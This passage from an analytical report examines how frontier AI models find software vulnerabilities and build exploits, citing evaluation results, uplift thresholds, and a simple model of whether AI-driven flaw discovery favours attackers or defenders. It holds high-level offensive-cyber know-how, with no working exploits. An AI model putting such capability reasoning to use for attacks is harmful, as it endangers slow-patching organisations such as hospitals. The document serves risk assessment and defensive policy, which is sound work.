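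OpenAI also had more direct evidence. In its Sandbox Bench, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol, and all but one of the vulnerabilities involved were zero-days. OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took over the operating system within 12 hours.

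Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents in its expert-led tests, while Irregular tested it without the public internet, which may explain part of the difference. The threshold requires exploits for "many" hardened systems but doesn't give a number, so the rating depends on judgement as well as test results.

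AI performance on tests of whole operations has also improved quickly. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and IAPS reports that AISI thought the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra passed AISI's hardest test in only five hours, although AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

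None of these results directly measures uplift. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. One way to meet the Critical threshold is to help an expert create a dangerous new threat. A trial with people could test either directly. The cyber thresholds mention neither novices nor experts and have no control group, so they describe what a model can do without specifying who gains from it.

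When OpenAI designs safeguards, it considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, and its worst-case scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software. Such an exploit doesn't require a zero-day. WannaCry, for example, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. A developer that tested only for zero-days could therefore miss a route to catastrophe that attackers have already come close to using.

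Tests of easier tasks are falling out of use as the best models improve. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used for the High level, an internal set of capture-the-flag tasks and *CVE-Bench*, because the scores were too close to the maximum. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists cyber evaluations under the Critical level but has no heading for High.

That makes sense for OpenAI's strongest models, but many criminals may use open models, which have no provider to refuse their requests. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on its narrow tasks, at all four difficulty levels. OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in February 2026. If open models lag by a similar amount on other tasks, they could have reached that level by the summer. Tests that use known vulnerabilities are still useful for measuring how much such models help ordinary criminals.

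### How new flaws become known ones

Because patches help attackers too, AI that helps defenders with discovery also supplies the raw material for N-day attacks.

In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Opus 4.6 found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, and Mozilla patched them in Firefox 148. Anthropic then used the same flaws to test how well its models could build exploits. Users who had updated were safe from the exploits that Mythos Preview built, but anyone still running Firefox 147 would have been safer if attackers had never learned of the flaws.

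The release of GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 increased both the supply of patches and the ability to exploit them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated all 81 new Firefox vulnerabilities the model found high severity and began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. The model built 948 Linux exploits, more than five times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol built with the same tools.

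Suppose defenders use AI to find 100 hidden flaws in the fictional Larkview library and fix them all in one update. A state had been secretly using three of them. It loses those three against the hotel, which installs the update in two days. But criminals can now study 100 fixes and attack the hospital, which takes six months. If each fix has an independent 2% chance of leading to a usable attack, the chance that at least one does is

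$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 87\%$$

With a single fix, the chance would have been 2%. The update protects the hotel from the state but exposes the hospital to criminals. Both could have been safer if the hospital had updated as quickly as the hotel.

As defenders find more flaws, criminals have more patches to work from, and states lose some of their zero-days. Both may rely more on N-days, at least against targets that are slow to patch. A trial's weights should take this shift into account. If the states in the earlier example used known flaws in 70% of attempts instead of 40%, their uplift would fall from 16 points to 13, even if the AI had not changed.

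Work on a known flaw can also uncover a new one. In OpenAI's test on recently disclosed V8 flaws, Astra found two unknown vulnerabilities and used them in its attacks. Participants in a trial could do the same, which is another reason to record which flaws each successful attack used.

### Will discovery eventually favour defenders?

There is a good argument that AI's ability to find flaws will help defenders in the long run, while its ability to build exploits will mostly help attackers. Expert attention is scarce, as Ptacek describes, so attackers and defenders each find only a small share of a program's flaws, and seldom the same ones. Most of the flaws that attackers find therefore stay secret. If AI lets defenders search nearly everything, they will find and fix most of those flaws too.

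A simple model supports the conclusion but makes it less comforting. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, attackers find a share *a*, and defenders independently find a share *d* and fix everything they find. The number of flaws that only the attackers know is

$$1000 \times a\,(1 - d)$$

| Share found by each side | Secret flaws left to attackers | Flaws fixed and made public |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 48 | 50 |
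| 50% | 250 | 500 |
| 95% | about 48 | 950 |

If both sides improve at the same rate, attackers have as many secret flaws when each side finds 95% of all flaws as when each finds 5%, and many more in between. The number of public flaws that slow patchers must deal with also keeps rising. Defenders gain only if they get ahead. For example, if they find 99% of flaws while attackers find 95%, attackers are left with about ten secret flaws.

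Defenders have some advantages that could put them ahead. Developers can give defenders a new model before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Attackers and defenders who use the same model will also tend to find the same flaws. In the last row of the table, defenders miss 50 flaws. If attackers with the same model find only a fifth of those, they have ten secret flaws instead of 48. Defenders can also search code before they release it, and a flaw they remove then never becomes an N-day.

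Exploits are less useful to defenders than to attackers. A working exploit can prove that a report is serious and help decide what to fix first, but the defender still has to fix the flaw. An attacker gets nothing from a flaw without an exploit. Organisations with too many patches to apply commonly postpone some of them, which could be reasonable because attackers have exploited so few published flaws. Postponing would become much riskier if AI allowed attackers to exploit far more.

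A trial with a fixed target also leaves out the effect of defenders finding flaws, because nobody repairs the software during the test. The experts in the earlier example gain 20 points on new flaws. If defenders find and fix 80% of those flaws before anyone can use them, only four of the 20 points remain, and the states' overall uplift falls from 16 points to 6.4.

The most serious objection is that finding flaws is only part of fixing them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that discovery alone doesn't protect users and that many maintainers already must sort through more reports with the same time and money. AI may not be ready to do all the repairs. The Hacker News (2026) reports research in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could struggle to fix a flaw completely or avoid adding new ones. An incomplete fix is particularly dangerous because it draws attention to the code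 while leaving even updated systems open to attack.

Installing the fixes is another problem. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% applied patches at least once a month. About half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about half worried about downtime. Faster discovery could leave these organisations less secure for years before it improves their security.

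People who find flaws may not report them, either. IAPS notes that an independent researcher can often earn more by selling a serious flaw to a broker, criminal or government than by reporting it to a project that pays little or nothing. It also describes a Chinese system that passes newly discovered flaws to the state, which either reports them to developers or keeps them for its own operations. In the simple model, flaws that are sold or kept add to *a* without adding to *d*.

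A state with enough computing power can also concentrate its search on the one program that a particular ministry uses, while defenders have to protect thousands. Suppose the defenders of a little-known VPN product find half of its 1,000 flaws, while a state finds 99%. The state would then know about 495 flaws that the defenders don't, however well other companies have searched their own code. However, IAPS notes that a zero-day may lose value as AI spreads, because more people will find the same flaw independently. The state might then have to keep searching instead of relying on a stockpile.

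It is also unclear how close defenders are to finding nearly all vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Cyber found flaws in Firefox months after Mozilla's large clean-up. Some may have been in newer code, but the clean-up may have missed others because finding them took a stronger model or a better search. If each generation of models finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will have to search the same code again whenever a new model is released, and attackers with early access to a strong model could find the flaws first.

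Even if defenders found every software flaw, attackers could still use stolen passwords, badly configured systems and machines that nobody updates. IAPS notes that some industrial equipment runs software whose makers may no longer issue patches. Without patches, defenders can remove the flaws they find only by replacing the equipment.
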